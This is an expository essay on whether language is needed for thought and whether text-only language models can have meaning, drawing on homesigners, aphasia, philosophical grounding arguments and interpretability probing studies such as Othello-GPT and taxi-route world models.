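Some concepts seem to develop only with help from language. The best evidence comes from deaf people in Nicaragua who never had access to a spoken or signed language and communicate with their own gestures, called homesign. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* explains that their hearing families don't sign and that they live too far from special schools or can't afford them. They are otherwise sociable and live fairly ordinary lives. Ballard, whose childhood memories James relied on, was once in a similar position, but researchers can test these adults while they still have no conventional language.

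In *Number without a language model* (2011), Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues tested four deaf Nicaraguan adults who had never learned a conventional language and communicated with gestures of their own. All four handled money and lived among people who count. The researchers asked them to show on their fingers how many things they had seen, or to lay out as many objects as there were in another set. They did well with up to three. With larger sets they were often close but not exact, and might hold up six fingers for seven sheep. Hearing Nicaraguans who had not been to school could do the tasks, so a lack of schooling doesn't explain the errors.

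This suggests that exact large numbers depend on something people usually get from language, though perhaps not on language in general. *The counting principle makes number words unique* discusses the Mundurukú of Brazil, who have a full language but no counting routine. They use their words for "one" and "two" precisely and those from "three" upwards only approximately. Both groups lack a memorised list of number words to recite while pointing at things, so that list may be the crucial tool. *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* reports that deaf and hard-of-hearing children who encountered their first language late had trouble even with sets of one to three, which were supposed to need no such help.

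The homesigners also had difficulty understanding mistaken beliefs. In a typical test, a person sees that a sweet packet contains pencils and has to predict what a newcomer will expect to find in it. Years of watching and dealing with other people had not taught the homesigners to answer such questions reliably. PH could answer them despite having hardly any grammar. Most likely, he learned to think about beliefs while he had language and kept that ability after losing language. This gives some support to Davidson's view that people grasp the idea of a mistaken belief only by interpreting speech. But the homesigners clearly had many thoughts, so the results don't support his larger claim that creatures without that idea have no thoughts at all.

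Chelsea, a woman whose hearing loss went untreated until she was 32, had similarly uneven abilities. Baldo and colleagues report that she learned only limited language after that. She did well on several tests of spatial ability but badly on those that required reasoning, including the picture stories. Her case is hard to interpret because someone who lacks language for three decades also misses most of what people teach one another through it.

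### Vygotsky's two roots

In *Thought and Language* (1934), the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky argued that thought and language have separate roots, and suggested how thinking can come to depend on language. Chimpanzees that use a stick to pull in a banana are thinking without speech, and a baby who babbles or cries for attention is using her voice without much thought. In his account, these two lines of development meet at about age two, when the child discovers that things have names and starts to use words to think. From then on, her thinking changes in ways that neither line would have produced alone.

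Vygotsky's evidence was the way small children talk to themselves. A four-year-old who is drawing and can't find the blue pencil may say aloud that she will use the red one and wet it to make it darker. Jean Piaget had regarded such talk as a sign of immaturity that fades away. Vygotsky thought it helps the child plan and later becomes inner speech. When he made tasks harder, such as by leaving out a pencil the child needed, this talk nearly doubled. Later studies that Baldo and colleagues review support him. Children talk to themselves more when a task is difficult, and those who do so more often tend to solve more problems. By their mid-teens, children report doing it silently.

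A child who understands a problem better may also have more to say about it, so this evidence doesn't prove that the talk causes the success. But Vygotsky's account fits the other evidence better than either the view that thought always needs language or the view that it never does. It allows for baboons that keep track of rank, children who use speech to plan, and adults who can still calculate after losing their grammar.

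### From message to words to sounds

A fluent adult's thought and speech joined long ago, but she still has to turn her thoughts into words whenever she speaks. The Dutch psychologist Willem Levelt gave the most widely used account of how she does this in *Speaking* (1989). She first prepares a message, which is what she wants to say. She then chooses words and arranges them grammatically, retrieves their sounds, and says them aloud. These stages can overlap, so she can start saying a sentence while still choosing its later words.

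Slips of the tongue are some of the best evidence for these stages. Someone who means to say "a weekend for maniacs" may say "a maniac for weekends". The speaker must have had "maniac" ready two words early. The plural ending stayed at the end of the phrase, on the wrong noun, so the speaker had prepared a grammatical frame separately from the words. Such exchanges nearly always involve two words of the same kind, such as two nouns. When people swap single sounds, as in "heft lemisphere" for "left hemisphere", the sounds usually come from neighbouring words of any kind. That difference makes sense if speakers arrange words at one stage and sounds at a later one.

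People can also get stuck between these stages. Italian speakers with a word on the tip of their tongue can often give its grammatical gender. S.A., one of the men with aphasia, could not name any of 60 pictures aloud but wrote the names of 24, so he had evidently found those words without being able to say them.

The part of an exchange that is ready early is already a word, as in the slips James discussed. Separate evidence for a message that comes before the words comes from S.O., who could not name a single picture in speech or writing, yet chose the right picture 61 times out of 66 when he heard a word. He knew what the pictures showed but could not get from that knowledge to the word. We still can't tell from his case how much of a sentence a healthy speaker has in mind before she begins it. She might have the whole message, or only enough to start.

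### Language and reasoning in models

If people can lose language and keep their reasoning, a model might have language with very little reasoning. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) argue in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* that this was roughly true of the models they reviewed. They distinguish formal competence, which is getting the form of a language right, from functional competence, which is using language to do things in the world. A model that writes "the keys to the cabinet are" rather than "the keys to the cabinet is" shows formal competence. Functional competence covers reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation as it changes, and understanding other people.

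People can also speak well without thinking well. Mahowald and colleagues describe patients with semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys general knowledge, who can still talk but no longer know that pumpkins are usually orange, even when shown pictures. So it is a mistake to treat language and thought as one ability and infer that a model thinks well because it writes fluently, or that it hasn't learned the language because it is bad at arithmetic.

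The models of 2023 fitted this account well. Their English grammar was close to human level, but they were unreliable at multiplying large numbers and could lose track of a story. Leading models have since become much better at reasoning, mostly through training that comes after pretraining. Mahowald and colleagues also predicted, more tentatively, that models that used language as people do would need or benefit from separate mechanisms for the two kinds of competence. Developers might build in these mechanisms, or the mechanisms might emerge during training.

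In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) looked for such a separation in five text-only models without instruction tuning, the largest with eight billion parameters. They chose five formal tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five functional ones, such as keeping track of which box an apple is in. For each task they searched for a circuit, the smallest set of connections in the model that could do the task. To test a circuit, they left its connections unchanged and gave all the others the values from a different input, for example "The key on the cabinet" in place of "The keys on the cabinet". If the model still gave "are" a higher probability than "is", the circuit was enough for the task. They accepted circuits that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance.

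They then measured how far any two circuits $C_1$ and $C_2$ overlapped, by dividing the number of connections they shared by the number in either:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|C_1 \cap C_2|}{|C_1 \cup C_2|}$$

The median overlap between a formal and a functional circuit was about 0.11, the same as for two circuits of 100 connections each that share 20 of their 180 distinct connections. If the models had something like the brain's language network, the formal circuits should have overlapped much more with one another, but their median was only 0.15. The models seem to have had many small mechanisms, with no single region for grammar.

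A second measure gave a different result. When Hanna and colleagues used the circuit for one task to do another, formal circuits did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, and functional circuits did better on functional tasks. So circuits can do similar work while sharing few connections. This is some evidence of a division between language and reasoning, but the functional tasks were easy and had answers of about a word, because the method needs tasks that a model already does well. Completing "France, whose capital," with "Paris" may depend more on which words go together than on the kind of reasoning S.A. did with brackets.

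In 2024, AlKhamissi and colleagues reported finding a language network in models with a method from neuroscience, which compares responses to sentences with responses to lists of non-words. Switching off the units they found damaged the models' output. Hanna and colleagues object that this comparison tends to pick out units with unusually large values, and that setting those units to zero would damage a model regardless of what they normally do.

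### Whether language can build thought

A clear separation between language and reasoning in a finished model would not show where the reasoning came from. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) raises this objection to the argument from the brain, because two abilities can use different mechanisms in an adult without having developed separately. Mahowald and colleagues largely agree about development, noting that babies learn new categories more easily when they hear a name for them, and that children who learn language late also start reasoning about other people late. They conclude that a model trained only on language could, in principle, acquire much of functional competence.

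The homesigners suggest that people need a counting list to acquire the concept of exact number. The men with aphasia show that people can keep using it after losing most of their grammar, even if they have trouble with some number words. A thinker may therefore learn a concept through language and later use it without putting it into words. If the same can happen in a model, learning everything from text doesn't mean that it must reason in sentences.

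But the human evidence doesn't show that language can build such a concept by itself. A child who learns to count can already tell two blocks from three, and she has the blocks in front of her while she recites the number words. The homesigners, who lacked number words, still had plenty of things to count. A text-only model has the number words and a vast number of sentences about counting, but the only things it has ever had to count are pieces of text.

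## Arguments on whether text alone can give meaning

A text-only model has processed thousands of sentences about coconuts but has never had contact with one. People disagree about whether "coconut" can mean anything when the model uses it. The oldest argument that it can't appeared more than forty years before ChatGPT and was about computer programs in general.

### The Chinese room, the dictionary and the octopus

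In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters. People outside push in questions written in Chinese, which he can't read, so he looks up the characters by shape in an English rulebook to find which characters to send back. With a good enough rulebook, the people outside would think they were writing to a Chinese speaker, but Searle would still not understand a word. A computer running the same rules has nothing that he lacks, so he concludes that it doesn't understand Chinese either.

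Searle's premise is that handling symbols by their shapes is never enough by itself to understand what they mean. A common objection is that he is only one part of the room, and that he, the rulebook and the boxes might together understand Chinese. He replied that he could memorise the rulebook, so that everything was inside his head, and still not understand Chinese. He assumes he would notice any understanding the memorised rules produced, which is doubtful because people don't notice most of what their brains do.

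Searle also thought that adding a camera would make no difference, because its signals would reach the room as more symbols to look up. If he is right, a model trained on photographs has the same problem as one trained on text.

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made an argument that depends on what a system has access to. Suppose someone who knows no language has to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) explains that she can look up one string of characters and find others, but she never finds out what any of them stands for. She would have the same problem with an English dictionary. "Coconut" leads to "palm" and "fruit", "fruit" leads to "seed" and "plant", and eventually she returns to a word she has already looked up.

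Harnad's premise is that symbols can't get their meaning only from other symbols, so some words have to be attached to things through the senses first. He called this the symbol grounding problem. Other words can then be learned from definitions. Someone who has learned by looking which animals are horses and which things are striped can learn from a definition that a zebra is a striped horse, and will recognise one when she sees it. Harnad was writing about older programs that followed explicit rules. To apply his argument to a language model, one also has to assume that an enormous amount of ordinary writing is no better a source of meaning than a dictionary.

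The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in 2020. In their story, two English speakers live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders. It manages small talk well. Then the islander describes a catapult she has invented for throwing coconuts, and later she asks how to use some sticks to defend herself from a bear that is chasing her. Bender and Koller predict that the octopus will fail, because it has never connected the words "coconut" or "stick" with actual objects.

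"Climbing towards NLU: On Meaning, Form, and Understanding in the Age of Data" (Bender and Koller, 2020) defines meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which usually concerns something outside language. Its premise is that a learner given only the expressions can't learn that relation. The definition is reasonable, but the premise is too strong. People choose their words because of what they intend and what they are talking about, so the words carry some evidence of both.

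The prediction has also held up poorly. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that models often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. This isn't quite a test of the octopus argument, because the octopus had only two people's messages to learn from, while the models were trained on accounts by people who build catapults. But critics can no longer assume that a text-only model that lacks meaning will make mistakes a reader would notice.

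### Meaning for readers, reference and grasp

Suppose a text-only model writes, "Coconuts float, so they can drift from one island to another." Someone who calls this sentence meaningful could be making any of three claims:

- The sentence has a meaning for its readers, who know what coconuts are and can use the information. Nobody disputes this.
- The model's word "coconuts" refers to coconuts, so the sentence is about them whether or not anyone reads it.
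- The model grasps what "coconut" means.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that readers can find meaning in a sentence even when whatever produced it referred to nothing. He imagined an ant that happens to trace a sentence in the sand as it crawls. A passer-by could read the sentence, but the ant hasn't referred to anything. Putnam also showed that a speaker can refer to something he only partly understands. He couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet when he said "elm" he was still talking about elms.

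The arguments against text-only models target different claims. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, notes that Searle asked whether a computer understands, whereas Harnad asked whether its internal states mean anything. A good answer to Harnad could therefore leave Searle's question open. Bender and Koller's definition of meaning combines the two questions, because a speaker who intends to say something about coconuts needs some grasp of what coconuts are.

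### Reference through a history of use

In "Do Language Models' Words Refer?" (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model differs from the ant because its words have a history. They draw on a tradition that includes the philosopher Saul Kripke's account of names. A student who knows almost nothing about Aristotle can still refer to him, because she learned the name from people who had learned it from others, in a chain that goes back to Aristotle. "Coconut" has a similar history, and the model's training texts are part of it. When the model uses the word, it may continue that chain, and that may be enough for the word to refer to coconuts.

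Kripke also required each speaker to intend to refer to the same thing as the people she got the name from. Someone who calls her dog Aristotle doesn't intend this, so she gives the name a new reference. If a model can't have such an intention, it may not be able to continue the chain.

Grindrod tries to avoid this difficulty by using theories of how words, rather than mental states, have meaning. One comes from Gareth Evans, who distinguished the producers of a naming practice from its consumers. Evans wrote about names, but Grindrod extends the idea to other expressions. People who grow, open and cook coconuts would be producers, because they deal with coconuts directly and can add to what everyone else knows. Someone who has only read about coconuts would be a consumer, but she uses the word as properly as anyone. A text-only model could only be a consumer. Evans required speakers to intend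 to take part in the practice, mainly because that intention settles which meaning of an ambiguous word they are using, such as whether "date" means the fruit or the day. Grindrod drops this requirement and suggests that what comes later in the conversation might settle the meaning instead.

His other theory comes from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who holds that people keep copying a word because it is useful to speakers and hearers. On her view, a new use keeps the word's meaning if this usefulness helps explain that use. Grindrod thinks a language model meets this condition because it has picked up many of the factors that lead people to say "coconut" where they do. He thinks a program that chooses each word by looking only at the previous one doesn't meet it. But the two programs seem to differ only in degree, so it isn't clear where meaningful use would begin.

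The reference of a new name is harder to explain by the word's history. If a model designs a catapult and calls it the Cocopult, a word nobody has used before, it can't have inherited the name's reference. Discussing such cases in 2024, Lederman and Mahowald suggested that these names could refer if models had beliefs and intentions. They also suggested that some philosophers could accept this, because those philosophers think a system has beliefs whenever attributing them explains its behaviour well. Philosophers with stricter requirements for belief will need another explanation.

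If what a word refers to depends on the word's history, it doesn't depend only on what happens inside the model. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) imagines two physically identical systems that learn only from language, one on Earth and one on a planet where people use "water" for a different liquid. The word "water" would refer to a different liquid in each system. Grindrod imagines a model trained on an elaborate artificial language in which no expression stands for anything. The model might predict the next token very well, but its words would refer to nothing. So researchers could know everything about a model's internal states and still not know what its words refer to. By the same reasoning, the fact that a model's words refer to something is hardly evidence that it has thoughts.

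### What training selects a state to track

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask for more than an inherited word. They want to know whether a model's internal states can be about things in the world, and they distinguish five relations that people call "grounding":

| Kind of grounding | What it connects a representation of coconuts to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Coconuts |
| Sensorimotor | Representations of how coconuts look, feel or taste |
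| Relational | Other words, such as "palm" and "milk" |
| Communicative | What the other person in a conversation means by "coconut" |
| Epistemic | Information about coconuts in a store of knowledge |

Only referential grounding connects the word "coconut" to actual coconuts, because each of the other kinds connects one representation to another. This is true even of sensorimotor grounding, which was Harnad's own solution. To explain why, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine brain implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do. A model trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings would connect the word "coconut" to the look and weight of a coconut. But it would still have learned from recordings of other people's lives, and something would have to make its states about coconuts rather than about patterns in the recordings.

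They propose two conditions for a state to represent coconuts. First, it must carry information about coconuts, as smoke carries information about fire, although the connection may be long and indirect. Text supplies such a connection because people who have dealt with coconuts wrote some of it. Most people know about enriched uranium only through indirect connections like this, and they can still think about it. But smoke doesn't represent fire and can't be wrong about it, so a second condition is needed. Training must have kept the state because it carried this information, which gives the state a function that it can fail to perform.

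Coelho Mollo and Millière find such a history mainly in the training that follows pretraining. For example, if a person scoring answers prefers "coconuts float" to "coconuts sink" because the first is true, training strengthens the states that led to the true answer. If one of those states later makes the model write that coconuts sink, that state has misrepresented coconuts. In a post about the 2026 published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they add, more tentatively, that predicting text alone may sometimes be enough, mostly in domains with strict rules, such as board games.

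Grindrod objects that it would be odd if a relatively small extra stage of training gave a model's states their meaning, since models were already impressive without it. Schüle (2024) similarly argues in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* that this stage adjusts a model's output but leaves its core semantic abilities largely unchanged. Both were writing about earlier models, and developers now rely much more on later training. But even a long stage of training might not select the right states. A state about coconuts could have been selected only if it affected some of the answers that people scored, and those people may never have asked about coconuts.

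*How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (Cojocariu, 2026), a paper by a master's student, argues that when people score a model's answers, training selects states that match the scorers' beliefs rather than the world. It contrasts the model with a frog. A frog whose eyes respond to shadows instead of flies goes hungry, so evolution selected its visual states for tracking flies. A model's answers succeed when a person judges them to be right, even if that person is mistaken. For example, botanists don't class the coconut as a true nut, but if the raters think it is one, they will reward the wrong answer and training will select states that fit their mistake.

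Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that people's beliefs are connected to coconuts, and that a pupil also learns partly by pleasing a teacher. This reply is good when raters check the facts, but weaker when they go by what sounds right. It also suggests that a text-only model is most likely to have states about computer code, because developers can reward it for programs that pass a test when run, whatever anyone believes about them.

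Cojocariu also argues that an organism achieves real grounding by living among things it cares about, so a child already has a connection to cats before she learns the word. That may describe how children begin, but it defines grounding as requiring lived experience, so no model could have it, whatever its states did. The objection about raters is stronger because it doesn't need this definition.

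Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that a model with such states understands anything or has a mind. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) therefore asks what reference achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that it may be a crucial step towards understanding, though probably not enough for it. Their 2026 post also suggests that a model's states may not match human concepts. A state researchers label "coconut" might track something with no human name, perhaps a mixture of coconuts, beaches and holiday advertising, and a model with only that state wouldn't have our concept of a coconut.

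### Meaning as relations between concepts

A model's grasp of "coconut" might instead depend on how it connects coconuts with everything else. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that Bender and Koller assume, without showing, that reference is the key to meaning. People have many meaningful concepts that refer to nothing. Anyone can reason that a king of San Francisco would presumably live somewhere expensive. People could also recognise a postage stamp made of glass, or one larger than a house, even if they had never thought of such a thing, because they know what a stamp does. Someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter so that the letter gets delivered.

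On this view, called conceptual role theory, a concept gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts. Piantadosi and Hill think a model can learn many of these relations from text, because the relations in people's minds helped produce the text. Astronomers similarly worked out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon, which gravity had caused. The octopus might know that coconuts grow on palms, have hard shells and contain a drinkable liquid. Its concept would leave out what they look like, so it couldn't pick one out from a pile of fruit. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to people who didn't know that water is H₂O and so couldn't have identified it by its chemistry. Those people still had a concept of water, though an incomplete one.

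Coelho Mollo and Millière object that relations alone don't determine which things the concepts are about, since many different sets of things can stand in the same relations. For example, a model can learn that left and right are opposites, that most people write with the right hand and that the heart is slightly to the left. But a mirror image of our world, where people called our right "left" and our left "right", would produce almost exactly the same texts. The model couldn't tell which world its texts described, whereas a child can because someone has pointed to her left hand.

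This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks relations alone fix reference. It matters less to Piantadosi and Hill, who think reference is optional and matters only for some concepts. It also affects "coconut" less than "left", because coconuts stand in so many different relations that few other things could take their place. Even so, conceptual role theory explains what it is to grasp a concept better than it explains reference, and its defenders need a reason to think that text contains enough evidence of the relations.

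### What a learner can recover from text

William Merrill and colleagues tried to answer this mathematically in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021). They considered a learner that never sees what expressions stand for but can find out whether any two have the same value. It might learn that "2 + 2" and "1 + 3" both equal "4". If every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, the learner can list all possible expressions in a fixed order and represent each one by the first on the list that equals it. "2 + 2" and "1 + 3" then get the same representation. This method groups expressions exactly as someone who knew arithmetic would, without the learner being told what a number is.

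This stops working in general when an expression's value depends on where it appears. For example, "x + 1" is 4 in a program where x is 3, and 8 where x is 7. Merrill and colleagues proved that for some languages of this kind, no algorithm can always work out which expressions match. Ordinary English is full of such expressions, including "here", "my brother" and "the coconut". But the proof only rules out a method that is guaranteed to get every case right in every such language, so a learner could still be right about nearly all the English sentences anyone writes. The positive result is also limited, because it assumes the learner can check whether any two expressions match and always get a true answer, which no collection of web pages provides.

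In 2022, Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Linzen asked when a learner could work out that one sentence follows from another. "Ada ate a coconut" entails "Ada ate a fruit", but not the other way round. They assumed writers who say only what they believe and tend not to tell readers what they already know. Such a writer will rarely add "Ada ate a fruit" after "Ada ate a coconut". If a model has learned exactly how often these writers produce each sequence, then sentence $x$ entails sentence $y$ when

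$$\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(\text{stop} \mid x)} = \frac{p(y \mid y)}{p(\text{stop} \mid y)}$$

The left side is the writer's chance of adding $y$ after $x$ relative to his chance of stopping there. The right side is the same comparison after $y$ itself, where repeating $y$ would give the reader no new information. Suppose that after "Ada ate a fruit", a writer repeats the sentence once for every hundred times he stops. If he also adds it after "Ada ate a coconut" once for every hundred stops, the two sides are equal, so the coconut sentence entails the fruit sentence. But he might add "Ada ate a coconut" after "Ada ate a fruit" ten times for every hundred stops, because it is news, and repeat "Ada ate a coconut" only once per hundred stops. The two sides then differ, so the fruit sentence doesn't entail the coconut sentence.

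Real writers often state the obvious to explain something or sum it up. When Merrill and other colleagues tried a similar test on language models in 2024, it detected entailment well above chance. But sentences entailed by the previous one tended to be more likely than expected, whereas the theory had predicted they would be less likely. So the probabilities do contain information about entailment, but the original assumption about writers was wrong.

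These results support Piantadosi and Hill, because entailment is one of the relations that give a concept its role. They don't help with reference, because a learner could get every entailment right, including that eating a coconut entails eating a fruit, and still have no way to know which objects in the world are coconuts.

### Whether grasp requires the senses

Some critics think that no collection of relations between words amounts to thinking. As Chalmers sets out their argument, language models have no senses, and genuine thought requires senses, so language models don't genuinely think. He rejects the premise that genuine thought requires senses by asking whether there could be a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never had any senses or mental images.

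The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna imagined a man created fully formed and floating in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that he feels nothing. Avicenna thought the man would still know that he existed. The man still has the capacity to sense, since he could see if someone uncovered his eyes. Chalmers goes further and imagines a "pure thinker", an artificial system with no senses, that proves there are infinitely many prime numbers. He argues that we can conceive of such a system, and that we should accept it as possible unless someone finds a hidden reason why it isn't. He looks for such a reason in several theories, including the view that all concepts come from sensory experience, which is plausible for the concept "red" but much less so for "two".

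Chalmers makes a good case that thought doesn't by definition require sensation. But he begins with a being that already has the concepts of number and proof, whereas Harnad asked how a system could acquire any concepts at all. Even if a being could think without senses, it doesn't follow that training on text would produce one.

Chalmers also describes a "pure thinker/talker", which is closer to a language model because it can take in and produce language as well as think. It could learn about Barack Obama from sentences about him, much as people learn about historical figures. Its concepts would still have limits. It might know that red is closer to orange than to green, and use "red" correctly in conversation, but rely on people who can see for the rest of the word's meaning. Chalmers doesn't claim that any language model is a pure thinker/talker. He says he is answering only one argument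 against thinking in models, and that others, such as the argument that models have no consciousness, need separate answers.

Applied to "coconut", the positions differ less about what a text-only model has than about whether that is enough:

| Position | What the model has | What it lacks or may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | Rules for producing the word | Any understanding of it, which no further program could supply |
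| Harnad | Links from "coconut" to other words | A link through the senses to coconuts |
| Bender and Koller | Patterns in how people use the word | A connection to what they intend to convey by it |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | A word whose history may be enough for it to refer to coconuts | Direct contact with coconuts, which reference may not need |
| Grindrod | A consumer's meaningful use of the word | A producer's dealings with coconuts |
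| Coelho Mollo and Millière | With suitable training, states that represent coconuts | Perhaps understanding, which they leave open |
| Piantadosi and Hill | Much of the concept's role, such as its relations to palms, shells and milk | Knowledge of what a coconut looks like |
| Chalmers | If it can think at all, thoughts about coconuts | A full grasp of their colour and taste |

Harnad disagrees with Piantadosi and Hill about whether a concept with no sensory part is an incomplete concept or no concept at all, even though they could agree on every fact about what the model has learned. Incomplete seems the better description, because a person who has only read about coconuts can still work out what would happen if she dropped one in the sea. She has seen the sea and dropped other things, though, so her concept depends partly on her senses. A text-only model would have only relations to work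 with. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that a model's training data alone can't show which meanings it has, and that researchers have to examine how its internal states relate to one another.

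## Decoding studies of whether a model represents concepts or wordings

Researchers can look inside a model for the relations between concepts that Piantadosi and Hill had in mind, but they also have to find out whether an internal state represents a concept or only certain words. Suppose a model reads English and French notices that a museum is closed on Mondays. If the state is independent of wording, both notices should produce the same pattern somewhere in the model's layers. An English notice with "open on Mondays" should produce a different pattern, although it shares nearly all its words with the first English notice.

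The pattern should also affect what the model writes. Let $h(x)$ be the model's state after notice $x$, and let $v_M$ and $v_T$ be directions that stand for Monday and Tuesday. A researcher could swap the days:

$$h'(x) = h(x) - v_M + v_T$$

Suppose the researcher finds both directions using only English notices. If the same swap also makes the model answer that the museum is closed on Tuesdays after the French notice, the model uses the same state for both wordings. Most studies have tested only part of this, usually whether researchers can read the content from the state.

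### Colours, places and dates

Some of what people write about colours reflects which ones look alike. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, tested how much of this three text-only models had picked up. They used a survey in which 51 people named 330 colour samples, and a colour space in which the distance between two samples matches how different they look. They ran sentences such as "the skirt is red" through the models and saved the states for the colour words. For the 18 most common colour words, they checked whether words for colours that look similar to people had similar states. The model BERT reached about 0.25 at its best layer, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement).

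Linear probes that predicted a sample's colour from the states seemed to do much better. The best scores for BERT and another model, ELECTRA, were between 0.74 and 0.78, after subtracting the probes' scores on shuffled colours. But probes that used only counts of the words near each colour word scored 0.70 to 0.72. The test samples also shared their names with the training samples, so a probe could do well just by learning where each of the 18 names belongs. Text contains some of the structure of colour, but a model needs little more than word counts to pick up most of what these probes found. Abdou and colleagues didn't test whether the models use this structure.

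Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether Llama-2, a family of text-only models from Meta, represents where places are. They ran the names of 39,585 places through the models and fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the model's internal state at the end of each name. On held-out places, the probe for the largest model accounted for 91% of the variation in the true coordinates. For places within New York City, many of them obscure, it accounted for only 36%. Similar probes for the year a historical figure died, or a song, book or film came out, accounted for 83% to 89%.

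Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that the map might come from the probe rather than the model. If the model had only a label for each country, a probe could learn where France is and put every French town in the middle of it. So they trained probes without any places from one country, then tested them on that country. For each place, they measured the error as the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. Random guesses would give an error of 0.5. For the largest model, leaving out the country raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probes tended to put the missing country in roughly the right direction but the wrong position. The model therefore seems to have more than country labels, although Gurnee and Tegmark accept that it might also have labels for larger regions.

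The states also varied less with the surrounding words than one might expect. Asking the model for a place's latitude and longitude barely affected how well the probe worked. But the probe did noticeably worse when ten random tokens came before the name, and, to a lesser extent, when the name was in capitals. Neither change affects where a place is, so the states are only partly independent of wording.

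To test whether a model uses such information, Gurnee and Tegmark fixed the value of one neuron that tracks release dates in the smallest Llama-2 model. They gave the model the title and creator of a famous song, film or book, followed by "was written in 19", and found that changing the neuron's value could change the decade the model predicted. This is good evidence that the model uses the information, but the test covered only one neuron and one form of sentence. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) uses the same data to look for curves and surfaces in the model's states instead of straight directions. If dates lie along a curve, pushing a state in a straight line could soon take it outside the range the model normally produces.

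### A board game learned from lists of moves

Board games are a cleaner test because researchers know exactly what a list of moves describes. In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. A list of moves shows where players placed their discs, but not each disc's current colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on the move lists of 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. They gave it no rules and no picture of the board. In new games, its first choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorising, they trained another copy after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. This copy still made illegal choices 0.02% of the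 time.

A nonlinear probe could read from the model's states whether each square was empty, black or white with an error of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that the model tracks which discs belong to the player whose turn it is, rather than which are black. They found a linear representation of the board once they labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty". So a probe can fail because researchers chose categories that differ from the model's.

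Li and colleagues then changed the model's states so that the probe's output for one disc changed to the other colour. They compared the model's new predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 when the states were left alone. They repeated this with 1,000 positions that no sequence of legal moves can reach. The errors still fell, from 2.59 to 0.06, so the model must have been using the altered board.

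Later studies found similar results in other models. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a four-layer transformer responded to such changes about as well as the original eight-layer model. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that the models learned similar features, which could be matched to the board without supervision with up to 99% accuracy.

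*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats Othello-GPT as a compelling example of an internal model of something external. But the moves completely determine the state of the board, so the board is external only in a limited sense. A sentence about a museum, by contrast, doesn't determine whether the museum is open. Othello-GPT shows that training on sequences can produce an internal state that tracks what the sequences describe, at least when they describe it completely.

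### Different routes to the same place

Players can reach the same Othello position through different sequences of moves, much as writers can describe one situation in different sentences. A model that keeps track of the position should allow the same continuations after each sequence. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of this called compression. Othello-GPT did well on it after training on random games, but a version that Li and colleagues had trained on championship games allowed different continuations after most pairs of openings that led to the same position. The two versions had looked similar on earlier tests, such as probing for the board.

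Vafa and colleagues also trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each ride was written as an origin, a destination and a series of moves such as north or southwest. Some models learned from the shortest routes, others from shortest routes with some random variation, and others from random walks. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal. But the map the researchers drew from the random-walk model's routes contained impossible streets and flyovers that don't exist. When the researchers forced a different turn 1% of the time, the model trained on shortest routes produced a valid route only about two-thirds of the time.

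A model may give a bad route because its map is wrong or because it loses track of its position on a good map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, therefore examined the internal states of the random-walk model. They averaged its states at each intersection to get a direction for that intersection. To test whether the model used these directions, they changed its state when a taxi was one move from its destination, subtracting the direction for the taxi's real position and adding the one for another intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the model chose the move that would have been right from the new position. With directions for randomly chosen intersections, it chose that move in only 8%.

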